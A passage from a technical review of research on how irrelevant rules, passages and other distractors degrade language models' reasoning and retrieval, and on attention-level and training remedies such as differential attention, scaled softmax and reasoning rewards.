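Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen open-weight models on logic problems with extra rules that were meant to share nothing with the problem. Each problem is a chain of four rules: if X₀ then X₁, if X₁ then X₂, and so on. Each X is a random string. The prompt gives X₀ as a fact and asks whether X₄ is true. The extra rules have the same form but use other strings, and their number doubles repeatedly from 1 to 128.

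Several models, including Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 27B, still scored 100% with 128 extra rules. Three small models fell to 80%. deepseek-r1:14b scored lowest, at 65% with 64 rules. It has no result for 128 rules because Islam and colleagues stopped testing most models once they scored below 95%. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, so the 95% interval is 84% to 100% for a perfect score and 43% to 82% for a score of 65%. The difference between the highest and lowest scores is therefore real, but the finer rankings are not reliable.

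A more serious problem is that the correct answer in this part of the benchmark is always "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score 100% without using the rules.

A second test in the same benchmark helps show which models might be doing this. Islam and colleagues took a chain of five rules and added a premise that contradicted its third link, X₂, which made "Indeterminate" the right answer by their scoring. Gemma 3 27B gave that answer in none of 320 trials, and Mistral Small 3.2, another model with a perfect distractor score, gave it in one. The models without reasoning training mostly kept answering "True". gpt-oss-20b answered "Indeterminate" in 72.5% of trials, so its perfect score with 128 distractors is better evidence that it followed the chain.

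The contradiction test also has problems. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer, and the prompt did not tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflicted. Most models were tested with only one distractor. The effect of the contradiction's position also varied, with four small reasoning models doing better when it came last and deepseek-r1:14b doing better when it came first. Still, the test is useful because ignoring extra premises is not always right. A model that discards everything outside the main chain would look perfectly robust on the distractor test but miss a premise that contradicts the chain.

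### A thousand passages

Language models that search the web or read long documents take in much more irrelevant text. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) hid one passage containing the answer among other passages, with the total length set at between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some of the other passages were easy to ignore, such as a repeated remark that the grass is green and the sky is blue. Others were about the same subject as the question but did not contain the answer. Gao and colleagues varied the proportions of these two kinds while keeping the total length the same.

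The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a public set of search-engine questions.

| Share of related passages | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| 5% | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 72.5 |
| 40% | 85.0 | 66.0 |
| 100% | 82.5 | 62.0 |

At 128,000 tokens, the first tenth of the related passages accounts for 14.5 of the 25 points lost, or 58%, compared with 10% if the decline were linear. Gao and colleagues call this share the drop ratio. (They attribute the 58% to another model, Qwen2.5-7B, but that model's accuracies give 63%.) The ratio was well above 10% for most combinations of model, length and question set, though it means little when the total loss is small. For example, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several places, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0%, 43.5% and 48.0% when related passages made up 0%, 10%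 and 100% of the added text and random Wikipedia passages made up the rest. It lost 5.5 points at 10% but only 1 point at 100%, so the ratio is 5.5, or 550%. The table above shows no early drop at 4,000 tokens.

Gao and colleagues explain the bend with the way attention divides its weight. If p is the share of related passages, the weight on the answer passage is about

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c).

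Here a is the weight the distractors would receive if all were easy, b is the weight they would receive if all were related, and c is the weight of the question and instructions, each relative to the answer passage. Because b is much larger than a, the weight on the answer falls steeply at first and then flattens as p, the share of distractors that are related, rises. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that do most to find the answer, a related token received on average about 340 times as much weight as an easy one. At p = 10%, related passages therefore receive about 97% of the weight on distractors.

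The formula matches the bend in the curve but not how far accuracy falls. With these measurements, it predicts that the attention weight on the answer passage would shrink by about 97% at p = 10%, but accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 72.5%. The formula must therefore be missing some step that connects attention to accuracy.

The "first drop" is also large in absolute terms. Each passage has 100 to 150 tokens, so 128,000 tokens hold about a thousand passages, and a tenth of those is about a hundred. When only 1% of the passages were related, or about ten, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.5 points. This removes much of the apparent conflict with QMFOLBench, where accuracy declined fairly evenly up to twenty rules. Both curves could be gradual over the first few dozen distractors, and only the study with a thousand passages includes enough distractors to show the flattening.

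Gao and colleagues then tested whether removing distractors restores accuracy. They started with 131,000 tokens and cut the text in stages, removing only related passages in one version and only random passages in the other. Down to 47,000 tokens, both versions improved accuracy by nearly the same amount. Removing related passages worked better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the remaining distractors, compared with 97% in the version that removed random passages. They conclude that most of the gain from filtering comes from shortening the text.

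Cutting the text also reduces the number of distractors. The rows with no related passages test length more directly, because only the easy filler grows. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 2 points as this filler grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, but the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B fell from 76.0% to 55.5%. With related passages only, the larger model lost 20.5 points over the same range. So length does little harm to the stronger model on these questions unless the extra text competes with the answer.

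### Why the results differ

The disagreement may come from how closely the distractors connect to the problem, but none of the four studies tests this by adding equal numbers of connected and disconnected rules to the same puzzles. Qwen3.5-9B kept a perfect score with 128 disconnected rules, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points with 20 connected ones. However, the Logic Chain problems also have four steps instead of five to twenty, their rules contain no "and" or "or", and the answer never changes.

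The closest substitute is the experiment with passages, which held length fixed. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.0% with easy filler, 82.5% with random Wikipedia passages and 62.0% with related ones. In GSM-IC, on-topic sentences also lowered accuracy more than off-topic ones. These results are good evidence that relatedness matters, although a passage on the same subject differs somewhat from a rule that shares a term with the solution.

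The effect of reasoning depth is less certain. Of the four, only GSM-DC reports results for combinations of distractor count and solution length, and its exponents are unreliable. QMFOLBench varies both but reports accuracy for each with the other averaged out. A large number of steps is clearly not enough to make a model fail. Without distractors, most of the Logic Chain models followed chains of 128 rules almost perfectly, though each step only required finding the next rule, whereas a GSM-DC step also requires a calculation. *GSM-∞* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports an S-shaped decline as problems become more complex, but that curve reflects the difficulty of the problem itself, not the number of distractors.

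The experiments isolate the effect of length better than that of any other factor, at least for a few models. GSM-DC doesn't control for length, and one of its two-step problems grows from two statements to sixteen. The placeholder test on Qwen3-32B suggests that a few hundred extra tokens would explain little of the decline, but nobody has run that test on Grok-3-Beta or GPT-4.1.

Models can be compared directly within each study because they all face the same kind of problem. The differences are very large. Adding twenty irrelevant rules lowered accuracy by less than one point for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 26 points for Qwen3-32B. The reasons are mostly unknown, because the models differ in size, training data and training method all at once. Size alone does not predict the ranking, as deepseek-r1:14b did worse with disconnected rules than several smaller models. Comparing the same model with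 and without reasoning avoids this problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 2.6 points with thinking and 21.5 without, and GPT-5.4 lost 1.7 points at high reasoning effort and 13.4 with no reasoning.

A distractor can be connected to the problem and still be easy to exclude, which matters for structural remedies. In GSM-DC, arrows run from the solution to the distractors but never back, so a program that follows the arrows backward from the question would never reach a distractor. A network that passes information both ways along the same connections would reach many of them.

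## Why does irrelevant text disturb attention, and does changing attention help?

A distractor can harm a language model's performance in at least two ways. It can draw attention away from relevant text, and it can make the model more likely to output the distractor's words. Most architectural fixes target attention. Their clearest results so far are on finding facts in long texts, which is easier than reasoning with those facts.

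### How extra text dilutes attention

Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which compute their weights separately. A function called softmax turns a head's token scores s_j into weights:

a_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j).

No weight is ever exactly zero, so every extra token takes a little from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores g above each of n equal distractors. Its weight is

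e^g / (e^g + n).

With g = 5, the relevant token's weight is about 0.91 with 15 distractors, 0.50 with 150 and 0.09 with 1,500. To keep the weight at 0.9, g would have to grow with the logarithm of n, from 4.9 for 15 distractors to 9.5 for 1,500. Distractors that resemble the relevant token reduce its weight far more. One that scores only 1 below it reduces the weight as much as 55 that score 5 below it.

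Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a general version. If the highest and lowest scores a head can produce differ by δ, no token among N can have a weight above e^δ / N, which shrinks toward zero as N grows. They call this dispersion. A transformer's scores stay within fixed limits if its tokens come from a finite vocabulary, its other layers are continuous functions and its heads use softmax. The proof also assumes that the head attends to the whole input and that its temperature, a positive number that divides the scores before softmax, stays fixed.

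The theorem gives no useful limit for some heads at realistic lengths. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Google's Gemma 2B on a file of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.69, so a typical head could put at most 7% of its weight on any one token. But the largest was 14.78, and at that value the limit has no effect until the input passes 2.6 million tokens.

Extra heads and layers can delay dispersion but not prevent it, because the theorem covers every head that attends to the whole input. Each layer normally adds its output to a token's existing vector, so the relevant token's information survives a layer whose attention has spread out, and a later layer can widen the score gaps again. Without these additions, one fully dispersed layer would make every vector the same in a network where all tokens attend to each other, and later layers could not tell the tokens apart. The theorem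 does not cover heads that attend only to a fixed window of nearby tokens, at least while the window is no larger than in training.

In a small demonstration, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, which is close to guessing. Dilution explains only part of this drop, because the task also gets harder with more items. Their sizes were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the average gap between the two largest shrinks from about 0.06 with 16 items to 0.001 with 1,024.

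Full language models tolerate plain filler much better. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among other text and asked the model for the code. When the other text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% to 100% accuracy up to 32,000 tokens. If the gap g between the evidence and the filler were 5, the relevant token would get about 0.5% of the attention weight at that length. Either the gap is much larger for such filler, or the model can work with very little weight.

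Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when Liu filled the same space with sentences of the same form as the evidence. The fall came mainly from sentences that gave the river a different code. Contexts of 32,000 tokens had about 50 of these on average. They are contradictions rather than distractors, since they leave the question without a single right answer. Liu could separate the effects of contradictions and distractors in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, because some of those had no contradictions. Sentences about the codes of other things had little effect there, and accuracy was 97% to 100%.

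Liu also measured how much attention the evidence kept in each of 126,473 trials on five small models. A logarithmic measure of that attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the correct code's probability fell, while the logarithm of length explained at most 8%. In contexts without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10%. The link between lost attention and wrong answers is therefore well supported for conflicting statements but weak for true distractors. The relationship also has a threshold. Qwen2.5-1.5B was nearly unaffected until the weight on the evidence fell to about 0.35, then failed quickly, which may partly explain why accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to attention. Liu did not alter the attention weights directly, so even the strong correlation doesn't prove that lost attention causes the failures.

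### Words that gain probability just by appearing

Dilution needs many distractors or very similar ones, but a single word can also shift a model's output. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, use the term contextual entrainment for a language model's tendency to raise the probability of any token that has already appeared in its prompt, whether or not the token is relevant. They asked five models factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, and preceded each question with a related fact (bananas are white inside), an unrelated fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or one random word ("Promotion"). In every case the model became more likely to answer with the word from the added text. False statements, such as "bananas are green inside", had a stronger effect than true ones.

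The increase is often too small to change the answer. These words typically start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context multiplies it by 10 to 100, so it typically reaches 10% at most. In a test on capital cities, a distracting sentence moved the wrong city from about 1,757th place to 38th among possible next tokens, but the right city stayed first. Related facts can even help: Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football" until a sentence about Russian in Russia made clear that the question was about languages.

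Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They attached a switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and trained the switches to widen the gap between the right answer and the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For capital cities, turning off 36 heads was enough, and the wrong city's average rank fell from 38th back to 1,290th. Accuracy on spelling correction and translation dropped by at most about three percentage points, and arithmetic was unaffected.

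Switching off the heads removes most of the effect, which is good evidence that they contribute to it. This isn't yet a general remedy, though. The method found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each of 15 kinds of fact, so a user would need to know the kind of question in advance. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the finding comes from a single model, and reports that entrainment affects the opinions models express as well as their factual answers.

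Making models larger does not by itself solve the problem. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured entrainment as the rise in a word's logit, the score a model gives a possible next token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They fitted E = a·N^b, where E is the rise and N is the number of parameters, so a negative b means that larger models show less entrainment.

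| Context before a question about Germany's capital | b, Cerebras-GPT (111 million to 13 billion parameters) | b, Pythia (410 million to 12 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| False: the capital of Germany is Munich | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Related: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Unrelated: the water is warm | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Random word: "Calculator" | +0.22 | +0.16 |

In Cerebras-GPT, the rise caused by a false statement fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the rise caused by a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at filtering out statements that conflict with what they have learned, and that a random word makes no statement to filter out. The pattern holds in both model families, but the explanation is a guess, since they did not examine the models' internals.

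The "worse with scale" finding is easy to overstate. In the largest model, a random word still gained less than a false one, and the biggest gain, 3.90, came from related true statements. Those statements also raised the right answer by 3.34, so the wrong word's net advantage was small. The models are also old, and none was trained to follow instructions.

Entrainment is a plausible cause of wrong answers that repeat a word from the prompt, but it explains less about arithmetic errors. A model that subtracts five small kiwis and answers 185 has used an irrelevant number in a calculation, not copied its answer from the prompt. Neither study of entrainment tests this kind of error.

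### Subtracting two attention maps

*Differential Transformer* (2024) changes attention by giving each head two sets of weights, or attention maps, and subtracting one from the other:

(softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ · softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d)) V.

Q₁ and K₁ produce the first set of scores, Q₂ and K₂ produce the second, and d is the length of their vectors. V holds the vectors that the head combines, and λ is a number learned in training. If both maps give an irrelevant token similar weight, most of that weight cancels, much as noise does in noise-cancelling headphones.

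Suppose that in the earlier example, with g = 5 and λ = 0.5, the second map spreads its weight evenly. With 150 distractors, the subtraction cuts their combined weight from 0.50 to less than 0.01, while the relevant token keeps 0.49. With 1,500 distractors, they keep 0.41 and the relevant token still has only 0.09. The subtraction removes noise, but it cannot restore weight that the first softmax has already spread out. Veličković and colleagues raise the same doubt. A trained second map could do better than an even one, but to cancel a distractor that closely resembles the evidence, it would have to tell the two apart.

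The main distractor test hides sentences in 4,000 tokens of text, each giving a "magic number" for a different city, and asks for the numbers of one or two cities. The differential model and the ordinary transformer each had about 3 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. With six sentences and two cities to look up, the differential model scored 85% and the ordinary transformer 55%. With only one such sentence, both scored 100%. After further training on long texts, the largest reported gap was 76 points, at 64,000 tokens with the answer a quarter of the way in. The differential model also focused its attention as intended. When the answer came at the end of the text, it received a 0.40 share of the model's attention, compared with 0.09 in the ordinary transformer, while irrelevant text received 0.01 compared with 0.49.

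The ordinary transformer in this comparison may have been unusually weak. Liu's models were no larger, and they scored at least 97% when the other sentences were about different keys, although their texts were shorter and they had to give only one code at a time. Better training might therefore close some of the 30-point gap without any change to attention.

Other groups have since built on differential attention. The original weights were not public, so *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) trained its own version, which needed significantly more computation and memory in practice. The original paper had reported a slowdown of only 6% to 12%. *Integral Transformer* (2025) proposes a rival design and compares it with ordinary and differential attention on 16 datasets from LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. It treats the results as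 a sign that removing attention noise could help with long inputs, and criticises the original paper for relying on artificial retrieval tests. This gives some outside support to the general idea, but repeating the six-sentence test with a well-trained baseline would be more informative.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research have released a second version, *Differential Transformer V2*, designed mainly for speed and stable training. It computes λ separately for each token and head. Unlike a fixed λ, this could let the subtraction adapt to the length of the input.

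### Sparse weights, and scores that grow with length

Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. One family of such functions is α-entmax:

a_i = max(0, (α − 1)s_i − τ)^(1/(α − 1)), with α > 1,

where τ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to one. For α = 2, any token that scores at least 1 below the best one gets nothing, however many such tokens there are.

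A simpler change keeps softmax but multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the input. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) uses s · ln N, where N is the number of tokens and s is a learned number. The relevant token's weight is then

N^(sg) / (N^(sg) + n).

If sg is above 1, this approaches one as the text grows. If sg is below 1, it still falls toward zero, but more slowly. The dispersion theorem doesn't apply because multiplying the scores by a growing factor amounts to lowering the temperature.

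The table gives the relevant token's weight under each rule, with s set so that the scaled version matches softmax at 15 distractors.

| Rule | Gap g | 15 distractors | 150 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Scaled softmax | 5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| α-entmax, α = 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Softmax | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Scaled softmax | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
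| α-entmax, α = 2 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A trained model would learn different scores under each rule, so the rows don't predict accuracy. They do show that scaling helps little when the gap is small. All the remedies also depend on the relevant token having the highest score. If a distractor scores higher, scaling gives it even more weight, and α-entmax may give the relevant token no weight.

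*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) compares α-entmax with softmax by entropy, which measures how widely the attention weights spread. Under softmax, entropy approaches the logarithm of the number of tokens, while under α-entmax it is at most the logarithm of the number of tokens with non-zero weight, which can stay small even in a long text. A single remaining softmax can undo part of this benefit, for example in sparse methods that first choose blocks of text and then attend only to those. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that the choosing step still spreads its weights widely if it uses softmax to combine scores from several heads, and uses entmax there instead. These guarantees about weights don't ensure that the model picks the right tokens.

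*Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) independently tested Scalable-Softmax, which scales attention scores, on passkey retrieval, where a model must find a number hidden in filler. At lengths beyond those in training, Scalable-Softmax improved accuracy for almost all the ways of encoding word order tested. *TabICLv2* (2026) also cites theoretical work showing that a factor of ln N is necessary to keep attention sharp as inputs grow. However, passkey filler is easy to ignore, so the passkey test uses the least harmful kind of distractor.

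Veličković and colleagues tried a version that needs no retraining and lowers the temperature whenever an attention head's weights are too spread out. In their largest-item task, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The gains are statistically significant but recover little of the lost accuracy.

Hiding irrelevant tokens from a trained model can reduce its accuracy. Liu blocked attention to neutral filler but left the evidence at its original distance from the question. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 52%, although the same filler had not reduced accuracy when it was visible. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps in position, which do not occur in training.

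### Do the gains carry over to reasoning?

There is some evidence that changing attention helps. *Differential Transformer* compares a differential model with an ordinary one on questions that require facts from several documents. The differential model scored 46% on HotpotQA and 36% on 2WikiMultihopQA, while the ordinary model scored 36% and 29%. GPT-4o judged the answers. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so either gap could be due to chance. After both models received further training on mathematics, the differential model was 11.3 points ahead on average across eight benchmarks, including GSM8K. It was 7.5 points ahead after another round of training on long chains of reasoning.

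These gains may have little to do with distraction. The differential model is better at predicting text in general. It matches an ordinary transformer with about 1.6 times as many parameters, and a better model should solve more problems of any kind. None of the mathematics tests included the same problems with and without irrelevant facts, so the results cannot show that such facts lower the differential model's accuracy by less.

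A second piece of evidence comes from Veličković and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemma 2B on 30 algorithms written out as text, such as sorting a list or finding a path through a graph. The version with adjustable temperature did better on nearly all of them, including on problems larger than those in training. This suggests that sharper attention helps with tasks that take many steps, but the larger problems were harder because they had more relevant items, not because irrelevant ones had been added.

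These methods may also help less with connected distractors, because sharper attention concentrates a model on the tokens it already scores highly. In the kiwi problem, the remark about size concerns the fruit the model has to count, and a model that includes the remark in its calculation has probably given it a high score. Sharper attention would not correct that mistake. A direct test would be to train an ordinary and a differential model on the same data, match them on clean problems, and compare their robustness drops on GSM-DC.

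## Does writing out the reasoning protect a model?

Chain of thought is the simplest alternative to built-in structure because it needs no graph or solver. A model that first writes down only the relevant facts could answer from those. On QMFOLBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 lost far less accuracy to distractor rules when they reasoned before answering. But a model can also write the distractor into its reasoning, where every later step can use it.

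### What a small transformer learns from logic problems

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a transformer that must answer without writing out its reasoning. Each problem lists facts about Alice (for example, she is smart) and rules (if smart, then evil), and the model must decide whether another adjective applies to her. The answer is "true" if the facts and rules prove that it does, and "false" if they don't. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules, and takes up to six reasoning steps to solve. The wording follows a fixed template, and the adjectives' ordinary meanings don't affect the answer.

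The model was BERT, a small transformer from 2018. Zhang and colleagues showed that it is large enough for the task by setting its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first applies one round of rules. This version solved every problem.

BERT did not learn such a solution in training. Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random and then computes the answer, while the labels-first method assigns true or false to each adjective and then draws facts and rules consistent with those labels. Either method can produce any problem in the set, and the correct procedure for solving them is the same. After training on rules-first problems, BERT scored 95.5% on new six-step problems of that kind but 57.3% on labels-first ones. After training on a mixture of both, it scored 95.6% on the mixture but only 55.2% on six-step problems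 from a slightly altered labels-first method.

One reason is the number of rules. An extra rule cannot undo a proof, so problems with more rules are more often true. Of the rules-first problems with 80 rules, 92.7% are true. Zhang and colleagues built a balanced set in which the number of rules barely predicted the answer, and on six-step problems the accuracy of the BERT trained on the original problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. They argue that only reliance on the rule count can explain the fall. That is a little too strong, because a BERT trained on the balanced set also did worse on balanced problems (94.4%) than on the originals (97.0%), so the balanced problems are probably harder. But balanced training also raised accuracy on six-step labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is good evidence that relying on the count had reduced accuracy.

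This shortcut could also make a model easy to distract. Adding an irrelevant rule raises the count without changing the answer, so it should push the model toward "true". Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Removing all such cues from the data is impractical. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also predict the answer, and combinations of cues predict it better. Of the rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true. Of those whose average rule length also falls in a certain narrow range, 97.5% are true, and of those that also have exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are. To balance a group in which a share p is true, we can keep only a fraction 2(1 − p) of it. For the last group that fraction is 1.8%, so the generator would have to produce at least 56 times as many problems.

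### Whole proofs and single steps

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, added proofs to the same problems. They trained two versions of BART, a transformer of similar size to BERT that can write text. One version writes a whole proof, ending in "true" or "false". The other writes only the next rule to apply. A symbolic program then applies that rule, adds the conclusion to the facts, and gives the network the updated problem. If the rule doesn't apply, the program runs the network again on the unchanged problem. The loop ends when the network outputs "true" or "false".

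The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all proof lengths. The BERT row is their own repeat of the earlier experiment.

| Model | Rules-first training, rules-first test | Rules-first training, labels-first test | Labels-first training, labels-first test | Labels-first training, rules-first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answer only | 98.5 | 84.7 | 98.6 | 75.0 |
| BART, whole proof | 84.5 | 75.2 | 93.9 | 80.6 |
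| BART, one step at a time | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 99.87 |

The stepwise system performs almost the same when the method changes. Enström and colleagues conclude that it avoids the spurious cues and that the whole-proof model does not.

The whole-proof model clearly learned one shortcut. Longer problems are more often false, and the version trained on labels-first problems answered "false" too often as length increased. On six-step rules-first problems it was right 76.5% of the time, but it recognised only 3% of the true statements. The evidence that the model also used the number of rules is weaker. Enström and colleagues point out that a version trained on balanced data generalised better, but that version also did better on the unbalanced problems (88.7% against 84.5%). The version trained on unbalanced data scored slightly higher on balanced problems (85.5%) than on unbalanced ones,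 whereas relying on the number of rules should have made it score lower.

The comparison also changes several things at once. Splitting the proofs into steps turned 840,000 problems into nearly four million examples. The whole proofs run backward from the question, while the single steps run forward from the facts. Only the stepwise system uses a symbolic program to track what it has proved. Enström and colleagues mention the extra data and add that failed proofs may have been hard for the whole-proof model to learn. Testing a stepwise network that kept its own record of the proof would show how much the symbolic program contributes. The whole-proof model, which did badly, is closer to ordinary chain of thought than the stepwise system is.

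The stepwise system's proofs were fully correct at least 99.1% of the time. Enström and colleagues sort the remaining errors into four kinds:

- The network writes a rule that the problem does not contain (up to 0.87% of proofs). It may leave out a premise, or write "courageous" where the rule has "fearless".
- It picks a real rule whose premises don't hold yet (up to 0.02%). In the examples given, it took the conclusion of the last rule for a fact, apparently because the facts come next in the input.
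- It stops too early with "true" (up to 0.007%), having proved a synonym, such as "adorable" when the question was about "cute".
- It stops too early with "false" (up to 0.02%), usually with one applicable rule left.

The program can reject a bad rule, but it does not override the network's stop signal. The synonym errors come from BART's earlier training on ordinary text, where swapping "cute" for "adorable" is usually harmless.

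### Distractors and reasoning models

Today's reasoning models write far longer chains of thought, and their training rewards them for right answers. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven such models questions from eleven existing test sets on document search, reasoning, tool use, social bias and attitudes to being shut down. They put a distractor before each question: random documents, random chat histories, or "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. Most of the distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens. The table shows average scores for five of the models.

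| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is the relative drop in the last row, and it depends heavily on the choice of average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can lower sharply, and the model in that row fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one tool-use test. With an ordinary average, its score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a relative drop of 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score falls from 80.2 to 57.0, or 23 points. That is still a large loss for a model that reasons at length, but it varies a lot between tests. Hard negatives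 lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 4.5 points on competition mathematics, but by 35 points on a set of logic puzzles.

The search tests used hard negatives from the original data. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other distractors, and automatic checks removed 2.7% of the examples because the distractor changed the question or gave away the answer. These checks are a weaker guarantee than QMFOLBench's theorem prover, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous text.

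Lee and colleagues then sorted the question-distractor pairs into five groups by how similar the two were in meaning. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Outputs were, if anything, slightly shorter with longer distractors, so input length doesn't explain the extra reasoning. More similar distractors seem to give the models more to consider. Tools such as a search function and a calculator raised scores when there were no distractors but lowered them when there were, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models relying too much on what the tools return.

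### Rewarding the model for finding the relevant text

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem through training. Their training set combines questions with distractors and with hints that contain useful information. The most successful method was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. One version rewarded only correct answers, while another added a "rationale-aware reward" for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of the reasoning, which a second model checks against the hint. The scores below are for hard negatives.

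| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| A special prompt | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Imitating example answers | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the relevant text | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

The extra reward adds only about two points for each model, and most of the gain for the two smaller models comes from rewarding right answers. The share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell during training, so the reward changed what the models wrote. Lee and colleagues say that scores without distractors also rose, so part of the gain may be general improvement.

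The largest gain claimed for Qwen3-4B is with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5. But the eleven scores behind the 55.5 have a harmonic mean of 44.7, so the true gain is less than half as large. The scores before training also differ from those in the earlier table of main results. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B scores 24.6 here and 32.7 there, although the paper names the same model for both. If 32.7 is right, the full method gained less than one point.

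Imitating example answers made both Qwen models worse. Training on distractors worked much better in GSM-DC, but its test problems reused the training templates, while Lee and colleagues made sure their training and test questions had little in common.

### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason more. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The correct answer is always 2.

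The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they told the model how much to think, using a token limit and phrases such as "think harder". In the natural version, they set no length, had the model answer each question five times, and compared its shortest answers with its longest.

In the controlled version, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. In the natural version with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. When the irrelevant material was Python code, o3 improved with more reasoning, while Claude Opus 4 dropped to about 80%. Models often reached the simple answer in their reasoning and then went back to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything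 in the prompt.

This doesn't conflict with the gain from reasoning on QMFOLBench. Counting two fruits takes no intermediate steps, so extra reasoning can only add mistakes, whereas a long logic puzzle is hard to solve without them. Gema and colleagues also found no such decline on GSM8K or GSM-IC, whose problems need steps. But the need for steps doesn't fully explain the difference, because on logic-grid puzzles, which need many, the longest of a model's five answers were again the least accurate.

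Extra distractors can even help. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions in the style of famous puzzles. One mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models matched the question to the birthday paradox and began to calculate. Adding distractors made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, and accuracy tended to rise, most clearly for o3.

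Another task, closer to spurious correlation, is to predict a student's grade from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time has by far the strongest correlation with the real grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Giving it sixteen examples of students with their grades largely corrected this. Without examples, results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning. The misleading link in this task comes from the model's general assumptions about students, so a few real cases can override it.

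### Does long reasoning cause the errors?

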